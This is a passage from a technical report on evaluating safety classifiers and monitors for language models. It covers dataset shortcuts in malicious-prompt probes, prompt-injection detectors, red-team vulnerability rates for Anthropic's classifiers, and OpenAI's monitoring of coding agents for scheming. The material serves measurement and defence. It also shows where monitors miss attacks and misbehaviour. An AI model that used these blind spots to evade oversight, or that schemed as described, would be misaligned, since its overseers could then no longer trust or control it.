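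Pooling can also hide skill. If a classifier ranked prompts perfectly within each source but scored every prompt in B above every prompt in A, its pooled AUROC would be 0.19. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) reproduces inflated and deflated AUROCs in simulations, and calls the effect the "AUC paradox".

### Holding out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how well detectors of malicious prompts perform on unfamiliar sources. The benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. For the main tests, Fomin merged one small dataset into a related one, which left 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign prompts and six contain both.

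The detectors are linear probes on the activations of four language models. For ordinary cross-validation, Fomin split the prompts into five parts at random, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so every dataset appeared in both training and testing. For leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, Fomin trained on all datasets but one, tested on that one, and repeated this for each dataset.

| Model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with each dataset held out |
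|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the gaps at 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the two figures for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points. Testing on the official test splits of six datasets did not reveal the problem. The Llama probe's AUROC there was 0.997 because the prompts came from the same sources as the training data.

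Fomin does not report a baseline that uses only the dataset each prompt came from, but the published dataset sizes are enough to calculate one. Scoring each prompt by its dataset's malicious share would give an AUROC of 0.97 and a Brier skill of 0.75 against the pooled base rate. Only about 2% of the malicious–benign pairs come from the same dataset, so a classifier could guess at random within every dataset and still reach 0.99 if it ranked all the other pairs correctly. The Llama probe's 0.996 implies an average AUROC of at least about 0.8 on same-dataset pairs, which shows some ability within datasets but is much less impressive than 0.996.

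### Does the probe rely on recognising datasets?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with harm. Answer length was a shortcut in some hallucination tests, and the dataset a prompt comes from could be another. Fomin trained a separate classifier on sparse-autoencoder features to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing at random and about 14% for always naming the largest dataset. With the raw activations that the main probe uses, accuracy was 89.1%.

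These results show that the activations contain the dataset's identity, but not that the safety probe uses it, and the evidence on that is mixed. The probe's weights overlapped with the directions that identify datasets far more than expected by chance. Yet deleting 14 features that Fomin classed as shortcuts changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, and seven standard fixes changed held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

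Single-class data are not the whole cause, because the gap also appears on mixed datasets. On five of them, held-out accuracy was 12.5 points lower than cross-validation accuracy. Fomin left out the sixth, BIPIA, because it is 95% malicious; including it raises the gap to 41.1 points. One of the five, jayavibhav, is half malicious, so knowing only that a prompt came from it gives about 50% accuracy. The Llama probe got 94.5% on jayavibhav's official test split, but 69.1% when Fomin held the dataset out. The probe had evidently learned to separate malicious from benign prompts within jayavibhav, partly through patterns it did not learn from the other datasets. However, the single-class datasets were still in the training data, so we cannot tell from this check how large the gap would be on a fully mixed benchmark.

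The held-out AUROC of 0.912 is not a good estimate of performance within a new source either, because it still pools the datasets and combines scores from 17 separately trained probes whose scales may differ. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Within the mixed datasets, held-out AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

### Changing only the base rates

An older medical experiment isolated the effect of unequal base rates. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined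 test set, a skill of 0.50 over the hospital rule. Its AUROC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH.

The team then built groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied the rate within each system.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUROC on both systems | AUROC at a third system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
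| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network seemed to perform better on new patients from the same two hospital systems when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis. Its performance did not improve at the third system and may have fallen, but with only 39 cases of pneumonia the size of any fall is uncertain.

### Weak references and familiar tests

In Fomin's cross-validation, the reference is too weak and the test data are too close to the training data. Either fault can occur alone. The island example has only the weak reference, because its forecasts involve no training. Replacing the pooled 50% with each island's own frequency brings the skill to zero.

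Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found the opposite case in detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an AI agent will read. Liu scored 15 detectors on each benchmark separately. For two benchmarks, Liu ran the same tool calls with and without the injected text, so harmful and harmless outputs had the same format and recognising the benchmark did not help. Even so, at a 1% false positive rate, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

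PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. None contained the attack strings in Liu's test, but they had the same form as the test inputs. Having seen an attack string in a different form did not help PIGuard. It had trained on 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had seen and 55.8% of the rest. Searching for duplicate attack strings is therefore not enough to show that a test is independent.

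An evaluator can correct a weak reference by using the existing scores to recalculate skill against a stronger one. If the test set is too similar to the training data, however, the evaluator needs new test data, because changing the reference does not make PIGuard's 95.1% on BIPIA an estimate of its performance on AgentDojo.

### References and weights for each stratum

A stronger reference gives each case the base rate of its own stratum. If stratum k supplies nₖ of the n test cases and has base rate πₖ, the reference's Brier score is:

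**reference Brier score = Σ (nₖ/n) × πₖ(1 − πₖ)**

For the two sources above, this is 0.09, the same as the classifier's score, so the skill is zero. Hamill and Juras recommend estimating the base rates from independent data where possible. They also suggest checking that a climatological forecast scores zero before scoring anything else. An evaluator of safety classifiers could score the source-only rule with the same code. If the rule shows positive skill, the classifier's figure may include credit for recognising sources.

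Even with this reference, an evaluator still has to choose how much weight to give each stratum. In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras give the example of two places where the forecast was a 5% chance of rain and it stayed dry. The climatological chance of rain was 5% at one and 25% at the other, so the skills are 0 and 0.96. Adding up the squared errors across both places before calculating skill gives 0.923, while averaging the two skills gives 0.48. The first method gives more weight to places where climatology makes larger errors. On a chat service, it would give each session from a product with 1% harmful sessions about ten times the weight of a session from a product with 0.1%.

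The alternative is to calculate skill in each stratum and average the results with stated weights wₖ that add up to 1:

**average skill = Σ wₖ × skillₖ**

This makes the weighting explicit, but a few harmful cases can greatly change the result in a small stratum, and an average of small-sample Brier skills can reward false probabilities, as with the weekly averages earlier. The formula is also undefined for strata with only one class, because the reference makes no error there and the denominator is zero. That applies to 11 of Fomin's 17 datasets, for which an evaluator can report only recall (if every case is harmful) or only the false positive rate (if every case is benign). AUROC is undefined within a single-class stratum too, so *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) excludes such groups and weights the rest by size.

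Weighting strata by size makes sense if the test set resembles deployed traffic. In a benchmark, the sizes mostly reflect what researchers could collect, so an operator should weight strata by their shares of its own traffic instead. Equal weights are better for judging performance on a typical source. In *Gate AI*, a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) calculate both pooled and equally weighted results over 16 benchmarks and treat a large gap between them as a sign of uneven performance. They also apply one threshold to every benchmark, which matters because a deployed classifier usually has one threshold, and a good average AUROC within strata does not guarantee that a single threshold suits every stratum.

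### Held-out sources and matched cases

Holding out whole sources tests whether a classifier works on unfamiliar data, but related sources should be held out together. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests. The probe's accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin held them out one at a time and 44.6% when neither was in the training data.

Harmless sources also need to be held out, because a test that holds out only attacks can miss a rise in false positives on new kinds of harmless prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set jailbreak detectors' thresholds to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions. At those thresholds, one detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it monitored.

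Evaluators can also make harm equally common in every source, as Zech and colleagues did with their 5% groups, so that recognising the source gives no advantage. If a source has no harmless cases, evaluators must create some that match its harmful cases in form. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, did this for probes that detect malicious prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate in the ordinary tests, but a rule that recognised the dataset would have been perfect, because one dataset supplied all the malicious prompts and another all the benign ones.

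Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o rephrased the prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, which suggests that the probes had relied on the form of the request. The training data contained no harmless prompts made this way, so training did little to discourage reliance on form. Matched prompts might therefore improve the probes if added to the training data, as well as improving the test.

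### When recognising the source is useful

Real traffic also has strata, so a developer could argue that recognising them is a legitimate skill. Hamill and Juras consider a similar objection, that pooling merely redefines climatology and the scores are correct under the new definition. They accept that scores can be calculated this way but advise against it. The comparison leaves out a known predictor, the varying climate, and the inflated scores make real differences between forecasting models harder to see.

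Whether recognising a stratum adds value depends first on what the operator already knows. Suppose 10% of the sessions on Monitor M's service come through an API and the rest through a chat app. If 0.91% of API sessions and 0.01% of app sessions are harmful, the overall rate is the usual 0.1%. A classifier that could only tell API sessions from app sessions would have an AUROC of 0.91, but its Brier skill against the overall base rate would be less than 0.01.

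At a cost-loss ratio of 0.5%, reviewing every interface session would bring 41% of the saving from a perfect monitor. But the operator's logs already show how each session arrived, so a classifier that flagged exactly these sessions would add nothing. Monitor M would bring 90%, so its skill over the interface rule is (0.90 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or about 0.83.

A classifier can deserve credit for recognising the stratum, however, if the logs do not identify it. For example, it might recognise from the wording that a session comes from an automated attack tool, even if it cannot tell which of the tool's requests are harmful. If sessions from that tool are more dangerous in deployment, the classifier has given the operator new information.

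The difference in base rates must also exist outside the test set. In a benchmark where every email is harmless, a classifier can gain accuracy by treating emails as safe, but in deployment this would make it miss the instructions that attackers hide in emails. Even a real difference may not last. Zech and colleagues found that pneumonia was more common in X-rays from Mount Sinai's wards than in those from its emergency department, and that a network could tell the two apart perfectly, probably because they used scanners from different manufacturers. Replacing a scanner could break that link, and attackers who learn that a monitor is more likely to flag one tool or product can deliberately switch to another.

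## Estimating skill from few harmful cases and incomplete labels

Dividing a test set into strata leaves few harmful cases in each, and a set that resembles real traffic has few in total. At Monitor M's base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 sessions contains about 10 harmful ones, though by chance the number could range from 4 to 17. Recall estimates depend only on these harmful sessions, so adding harmless ones does not make the estimates more precise.

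### Exact intervals

Suppose a classifier catches 9 of 10 harmful sessions. The textbook 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, would run from 71% to an impossible 109%. An exact interval uses the binomial distribution instead:

1. The lower limit is the recall at which a classifier would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 9 or more of the 10. This is 56%.
2. The upper limit is the recall at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 9 or fewer. This is 99.7%.

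In its guidance on diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers report recall as a fraction and a percentage, with a 95% interval. It describes both exact intervals and score intervals, which are approximate and usually narrower. If a classifier catches 9 out of 10 harmful cases, the score interval for its recall is 60% to 98%.

The false positive rate is much more certain. If the classifier flags 100 of the 9,990 harmless sessions, the interval is about 0.8% to 1.2%. Most of the uncertainty in a skill score therefore comes from recall. If the false positive rate and the cost-loss ratio are both 1%, the relative economic value V is 0.80 at a recall of 90%, 0.45 at the lower limit for recall, and 0.90 at the upper limit.

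The miss rate also remains uncertain when a test has no misses. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so no misses in 60 attacks is still compatible with a miss rate of nearly 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to finding no harm in a sample. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested language models that scan agents' transcripts for problems such as leaked answers. They calculate that 59 transcripts in which the reviewer finds no problems are enough to rule out a 5% problem rate if the reviewer never misses one, but a reviewer who misses half would need 119. Ruling out a 0.1% rate would take about 3,000 and 6,000 transcripts respectively.

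To estimate a scanner's recall, Mohl and colleagues suggest collecting about 100 confirmed problems. On Monitor M's service, a random sample would need about 100,000 sessions to contain 100 harmful ones. If the monitor caught 95 of them, the confidence interval for its recall would be 89% to 98%.

### Bootstrapping a skill score

A skill score combines several uncertain quantities, including the performance of the reference. The bootstrap estimates their joint effect by redrawing the test set many times:

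1. Draw cases at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Some cases will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Score the classifier and the reference on this same set. If the reference's base rate is an estimate, redraw the data behind it and estimate it again.
3. Calculate the skill.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of results.

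Testing both methods on the same cases usually narrows the confidence interval for the difference between them, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Suppose a new classifier catches 95 of 100 harmful sessions and the old one catches 88. Both catch 87 of them, the new one alone catches 8, and the old one alone catches 1. The 95% interval for the difference in recall is about 1 to 13 percentage points. Treating the results as coming from separate sets of sessions would give about −1 to 15, which includes zero.

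The reference's base rate can matter as much as the classifier's errors. Finding 10 harmful sessions in 10,000 gives a 95% interval for the base rate of about 0.05% to 0.18%. Over that interval, V at a cost-loss ratio of 1% ranges from 0.69 to 0.85, even if recall is exactly 90% and the false positive rate exactly 1%.

Brier skill is also unstable. *Forecast verification* warns that rarer events require larger samples. With corrected probabilities and its usual error rates, Monitor M has a Brier skill of −0.03 on a sample with 4 harmful sessions and 0.11 on one with 17. A developer with 10,000 labelled sessions might not know whether the monitor beats the base rate on this measure.

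The bootstrap is unreliable with so few harmful cases. For 9 catches out of 10, it gives a recall interval of 70% to 100%, while the exact interval is 56% to 99.7%. For 10 out of 10, every redrawn set has perfect recall, so the bootstrap interval has no width. Mohl and colleagues had this problem when their scanners and human reviewers agreed perfectly. An exact interval for recall should therefore accompany a bootstrap interval for skill.

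When several harmful sessions come from the same user, each redraw should sample whole users, with all their sessions, instead of single sessions. If one attacker sends ten versions of a request, a classifier will tend to catch or miss them together. Suppose 100 harmful sessions come from 10 users, with 10 sessions each, and the outcomes for the same user have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 sessions then contain as much information about recall as 18 independent ones. *TriDrive* (2026), a paper on monitoring drivers, redraws whole drivers 2,000 times and compares the systems on identical events.

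*High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026) resamples whole accounts to compare two watch lists of 25 accounts. The first list has the accounts with the most flagged replies, and the second has those with the highest share of flagged replies. On held-out data, the second list's flagging rate was about 1.85 times the first's, with an interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.2.

An interval computed by resampling reflects only the variation in what was resampled. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compares eight monitors by resampling questions and notes that its intervals don't show how another monitor would behave. Similarly, resampling prompts from five jailbreak methods doesn't show how a classifier would perform against a sixth.

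### When people review only the flags

Operators often review only the sessions a classifier flags. This lets them estimate precision but not recall, because they haven't looked for harmful sessions the classifier missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example from economics, in which a language model labelled job postings as remote or not. A researcher who read a sample of the postings labelled "remote" would have found that almost all of them were, but would not have discovered the remote postings the model had missed.

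Medical researchers call the resulting error partial verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients, 100 of whom have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of these 100 patients and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan's recall is 50/55, or 91%. But applying the cancer rate in each biopsied group to the whole group gives about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the corrected recall is 67/117, or 57%.

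The correction works if patients with the same scan result are selected for biopsy at random, rather than because of some other sign of cancer. An operator can guarantee this by choosing unflagged sessions for review at random. The operator then weights each sampled session by the number of sessions it represents. The table shows a typical result for a million sessions on Monitor M's service.

| | Sessions | Reviewed | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
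|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,940 | 10,940 | 950 | 1 | 950 |
| Not flagged | 989,060 | 100,000 | 5 | 9.89 | 49 |

The estimated recall is 950/(950 + 49), or 95%, with an interval of about 89% to 98%. At $5 per review, the unflagged sample costs $500,000 to review. If each harmful session causes a $500 loss, that equals the total cost of harm on the service without a monitor.

A sample of 10,000 would cost $50,000 but would usually contain no misses. Estimated recall would then be 100%, with a lower limit of 72%. A single miss would reduce the estimate to 91%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in a published study of a cervical cancer test, where one missed case would have reduced the corrected recall from 100% to 70%.

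A language model can reduce the labour needed to find missed cases. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a keyword screen to find police crash reports that mention pregnancy. It reviews the flagged reports in detail, but asks a model only one question about each report in a large random sample of the rest. People then check the reports that the model identifies as missed. Cases that both the screen and the model miss remain undetected. Using different methods to verify flagged and unflagged cases can also bias recall estimates in either direction, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*.

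Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to sample more heavily where errors seem likely. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide the data into strata, sample uncertain cases more often within each, and give those cases less weight to compensate. For a classifier of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 900 chosen at random. The gains were much smaller on most other datasets.

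Oversampling high-scoring unflagged sessions helps less with harmful sessions that the monitor scored low. Suppose 40 of Monitor M's 50 misses are among the 10,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores. An operator who labels all of these and a random 10,000 of the rest will probably find 40 misses and estimate a recall of 96%. But the lower confidence limit is about 70%, because finding no harm in the random sample does not rule out several hundred misses among the 979,060 unlabeled sessions. Leaving out the low-scoring sessions entirely would be worse, since weighting cannot correct for sessions that had no chance of being selected.

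Mohl and colleagues used a similar design for their scanners. They aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted the results. After people reviewed 167 of 895 transcripts, one scanner for broken tools had an estimated recall of 74% (interval 42% to 100%). The team struggled to find 100 confirmed problems even though it oversampled flagged transcripts.

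### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI's 2026 account of monitoring its own coding agents is an example of evidence drawn mostly from flagged cases. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with other incidents.

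These figures show that the workload is manageable, at about seven moderate alerts a day, and that the monitor improves on waiting for employees to report problems, because it found everything they reported and more. Operators could measure the monitor's precision by reviewing the alerts, but they should calculate it separately for real incidents and tests, since tests add harmful cases that ordinary traffic would not contain.

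We can infer little about how often scheming occurred from the absence of top-level alerts unless we know the monitor's recall for it. If the monitor catches 95% of scheming, even a single case would probably have triggered an alert. At 10% recall, 28 cases would still have about a 5% chance of triggering none.

The employee reports are better evidence, because people made them separately from the monitor. If the ten reported cases were a random sample of the harmful cases, the monitor flagging all ten would put its recall above 74% with 95% confidence. But employees and the monitor are probably both more likely to notice obvious misbehaviour. Suppose 40 of 100 harmful trajectories are obvious and 60 are subtle. If the monitor catches all of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, while employees report a quarter of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, the monitor will have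 flagged all 10 reported cases, but its recall will be only 52%.

Reviewing random unflagged trajectories would avoid this bias but could not precisely estimate how common very rare behaviour is. If reviewers found nothing in 3,000 trajectories, the rate could still be nearly 0.1%, which would mean almost 20,000 cases in 20 million trajectories. Deliberate tests are more efficient because the operator knows how many were run, but they measure recall only for the behaviours tested.

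### Errors in the labels

The calculations so far assume that reviewers are always right. Suppose reviewers wrongly call 0.1% of harmless sessions harmful. In the sample of 100,000 unflagged sessions, they would report about 100 false misses along with the 5 real ones, and Monitor M's estimated recall would fall from 95% to 48%. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss.

Label errors in a benchmark can also inflate one error rate more than the other. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces a prompt filter from the company Astroware AI. The company reviewed 1,420 cases in which the filter disagreed with a benchmark's labels. It judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful, such as "Write a plan for world domination", but that only 3% of the apparent false positives were mislabelled. Correcting the labels reduced the miss rate of the filter's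 smaller model from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

The paper calls its corrected results conservative, but the review covered only disagreements between the filter and the benchmark, and it used the company's own definition of harm. If the benchmark labels some harmless prompts as harmful, the filter may have flagged some of them too. The review would not have covered these false alarms, so they would still count as hits.

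For example, on 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled safe, the filter's original error rates give 905 apparent hits and 95 apparent misses. Relabelling 77% of the apparent misses as safe lowers the false positive rate from 4.3% to 4.0%. But if 5% of the apparent hits are also harmless, the true rate is 7.9%.

The FDA calls this practice "discrepant resolution" and advises against using it to estimate recall or the false positive rate. An unbiased estimate requires a reliable standard and a check of at least some cases where the test and the original label agree. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* uses a more careful approach. A third test matched the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the study did not change any results because nobody had retested the cases where the first two tests agreed.

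Reviewers should also work without seeing the classifier's output. In the study by Mohl and colleagues, the people who checked the test transcripts could see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

### When traffic changes

Even accurate labels go out of date as users adapt, so an operator might estimate the current base rate from the number of flags. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for measuring rare failures, multiplies the flag rate by precision and divides by recall. This works only if precision and recall stay constant, but precision usually changes with the base rate. If harm on Monitor M's service doubled to 0.2%, using the old precision of 8.7% would give an estimate of 0.11%.

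The earlier correction for the SWE-chat judge's false positives works better:

**base rate = (flag rate − F) / (H − F)**

This gives the correct 0.2%, but it is very sensitive to the false positive rate, F. A rise in F from 1% to 1.1% would also make the base rate appear to double. The operator could tell which had happened by reviewing a new sample of flags, because precision would rise to 16% if the base rate had really doubled but fall to 8% if only F had risen. The operator could then use the current base rate to correct the monitor's probabilities and update the reference.

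A fall in recall is harder to detect. Suppose the operator labels 100,000 random unflagged sessions each month and investigates if at least 10 contain harm. With recall at 95%, the operator would investigate needlessly in about 3% of months. If attackers found a method that reduced recall to 90%, misses would double, but the operator would investigate in only a little over half of months. Combining several months of labels would make the estimate more precise, but it would slow the response and could average periods with different recall.

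### Scores for extreme events

Weather forecasters often raise the threshold for an event, for example from heavy rain to extreme rain, to see whether their skill lasts. The ordinary error rate is useless for this because, as the event becomes rarer, it increasingly favours a forecast that never predicts it. *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes* (Legrand, Naveau and Oesting, 2021) shows that dividing the error rate by the base rate does not solve the problem, because never predicting the event then always scores 1, while the penalty for always predicting it grows without limit.

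Legrand and colleagues instead divide the errors by the number of cases in which the event occurs or the forecaster predicts it. The result equals one minus the critical success index. Both trivial rules approach the worst score of 1, but so do many good forecasts. They prove that if the most extreme outcomes come mainly from unpredictable noise, even a forecaster who knows exactly how the predictable part works will do no better in the limit than the trivial rules. They therefore propose a second measure that includes only cases where both the forecast and the outcome exceed a lower threshold.

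Ferro and Stephenson's symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI), from 2011, takes a different approach. It compares the logarithms of the hit rate H and the false positive rate F:

**SEDI = ln[F(1 − H) / (H(1 − F))] / ln[FH(1 − F)(1 − H)]**

A random forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The next table shows a hypothetical forecaster who predicts each event as often as it occurs and has a hit rate equal to the cube root of the base rate.

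| Base rate | Hit rate | Critical success index | Peirce score | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 22% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

As events become rarer, the critical success index and the Peirce score fall towards zero, while SEDI settles at 0.50. SEDI is stable because it measures how quickly the hit rate falls relative to the false positive rate. Even at a base rate of 0.01%, the forecaster finds events about 460 times as often as chance would. *FuXi-Extreme* (2023) uses SEDI to evaluate an AI model's forecasts of extreme rain and wind because of this stability. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) prefers the Peirce score because it does not explicitly depend on the base rate. However, the table shows that the Peirce score can still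 fall if rarer events are harder to predict. For forecasts that give a full range of probabilities, *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) proposes a separate index between 0 and 1.

SEDI could help a developer compare a classifier's performance on mild, serious and catastrophic misuse, if the more serious kinds are also rarer and harder to recognise. It is a poor guide to whether the classifier is good enough, since a classifier with a SEDI of 0.50 can miss 95% of harmful cases, and doubling Monitor M's false alarms would leave its SEDI at 0.98. SEDI also doesn't make up for having few harmful cases. If a classifier catches 9 of 10 harmful cases with a false positive rate of 1%, the confidence limits for recall correspond to SEDIs from 0.80 to almost 1.

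## Writing the performance claim

Readers of a published claim about a safety classifier rarely have the data behind it. To judge what the classifier adds, they need to know what the developer compared it with, which cases the comparison used, and how many false alarms the classifier raised.

### Anthropic's 2025 figures

In February 2025, Anthropic reported a test of its weapons-related filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers' skill is therefore (86 − 4.4)/86, or 0.95, with the unguarded model as the reference.

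Anthropic also wrote that the guarded system refused over 95% of the attempts. This figure is close to the classifiers' skill only by coincidence, because it includes the 14% of attempts that Claude blocked without help. If Claude alone had blocked 90%, the same refusal rate would have meant a skill of only 0.56.

Comparing the classifiers with the unguarded model is a sensible way to decide whether to use classifiers at all, but a buyer can't learn from it whether a much cheaper filter would have been enough. The announcement gives no result for a keyword list or a prompted language model on the same prompts. The classifiers' skill over a keyword list would be 0.78 if the list had cut the success rate to 20%, but 0.27 if the list had cut it to 6%.

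In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from ordinary traffic, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased compute use by 23.7%. Anthropic published both figures alongside the success rates, which is more than many developers do.

The success rates also depend on what counts as success. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare each response with a list of topics that a full answer would cover, and counted the response as a success if it covered a minimum number of them. A higher minimum would lower both success rates, but the skill could rise or fall.

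### A flag rate on unlabelled traffic

The 2026 version is a cascade whose first stage is an activation probe. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on a month of production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries". But the 0.05% is a share of all queries, and Cunningham and colleagues report no labels showing which were harmless.

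The flag rate includes both hits and false alarms. The table shows what a flag rate of 0.05% would mean at three possible base rates if the system caught 95% of harmful queries.

| Harmful share of traffic | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.049% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 0.041% | 19% |
| 0.05% | 0.0025% | 95% |

The false positive rate cannot be much above 0.05% in any of these cases, so the figure is good evidence that the system rarely blocks harmless queries. It does not indicate precision, which could be almost anything. Reviewing a few hundred of the flagged queries would be enough to estimate it.

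Anthropic also calls the 0.05% refusal rate an 87% drop from the original system. That compares it with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, which was the difference between guarded and unguarded refusal rates on another model. The sample was too small to distinguish that difference from zero. Cunningham and colleagues give three other refusal rates for production traffic that would make better reference points.

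| Reference | Refusal rate | Reduction achieved by the 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in refusals reported in 2025 | 0.38 points | 87% |
| Last-generation system, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 0.073% | 32% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 0.038% | −32% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 0.036% | −39% |

The 2026 version refuses more queries than the two intermediate designs. Its clearest advantage is its lower computation, which is 3.5% of the last-generation system's, compared with 150% for the exchange classifier and 28% for the cascade.

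### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

To measure robustness, Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers, who try to defeat a system in order to test it, to attack each design. They counted a single attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The production version had one such vulnerability in 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand. The exact intervals below were calculated for this report from the published counts.

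| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) |

The production version has a skill of 0.73 relative to the previous generation, with an interval from −0.80 to 0.99. The true improvement may be large, but one vulnerability is too few to establish that. The interval is also too narrow, because it treats queries as independent, and one red-teamer may send thousands while refining a single idea. The vulnerability rate would also fall if testers sent more hopeless queries. The team changed the questions and payments between rounds, and the systems guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the choice of model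 mattered much.

Unlike the 2025 announcement, the 2026 paper includes a low-compute alternative, a linear probe. The team compared it with two separately trained classifiers on about 7,000 red-team exchanges, setting all three to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the larger one, while adding almost no compute. The larger classifier therefore had little skill over the probe. Its value came from being used with the probe, because the combination worked better than either alone. The team chose the combination's weights on the test data, which slightly inflates its measured performance, but equal weights did nearly as well.

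The probe did flag more benign scientific requests. Although it took little compute to run, its training labels came from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, so a developer starting from nothing could not have made it in an afternoon.

### Laboratory system cards

A system card is the safety report that a laboratory publishes with a new model. OpenAI built several test sets for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from cases that its earlier models had handled badly. It warns repeatedly that error rates on these sets do not represent ordinary traffic.

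Selecting hard cases can also put the reference at a disadvantage. In one test, attacker models wrote biological prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, refused 5.8% of the high-risk prompts and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%, which gives Astra a skill of 0.97. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models were expected to score low. The comparison resembles scoring a forecaster against persistence only on days when the weather changed. An attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training wrote half of the prompts, which helps to show that Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks, but GPT-5.6 Sol is still at a disadvantage.

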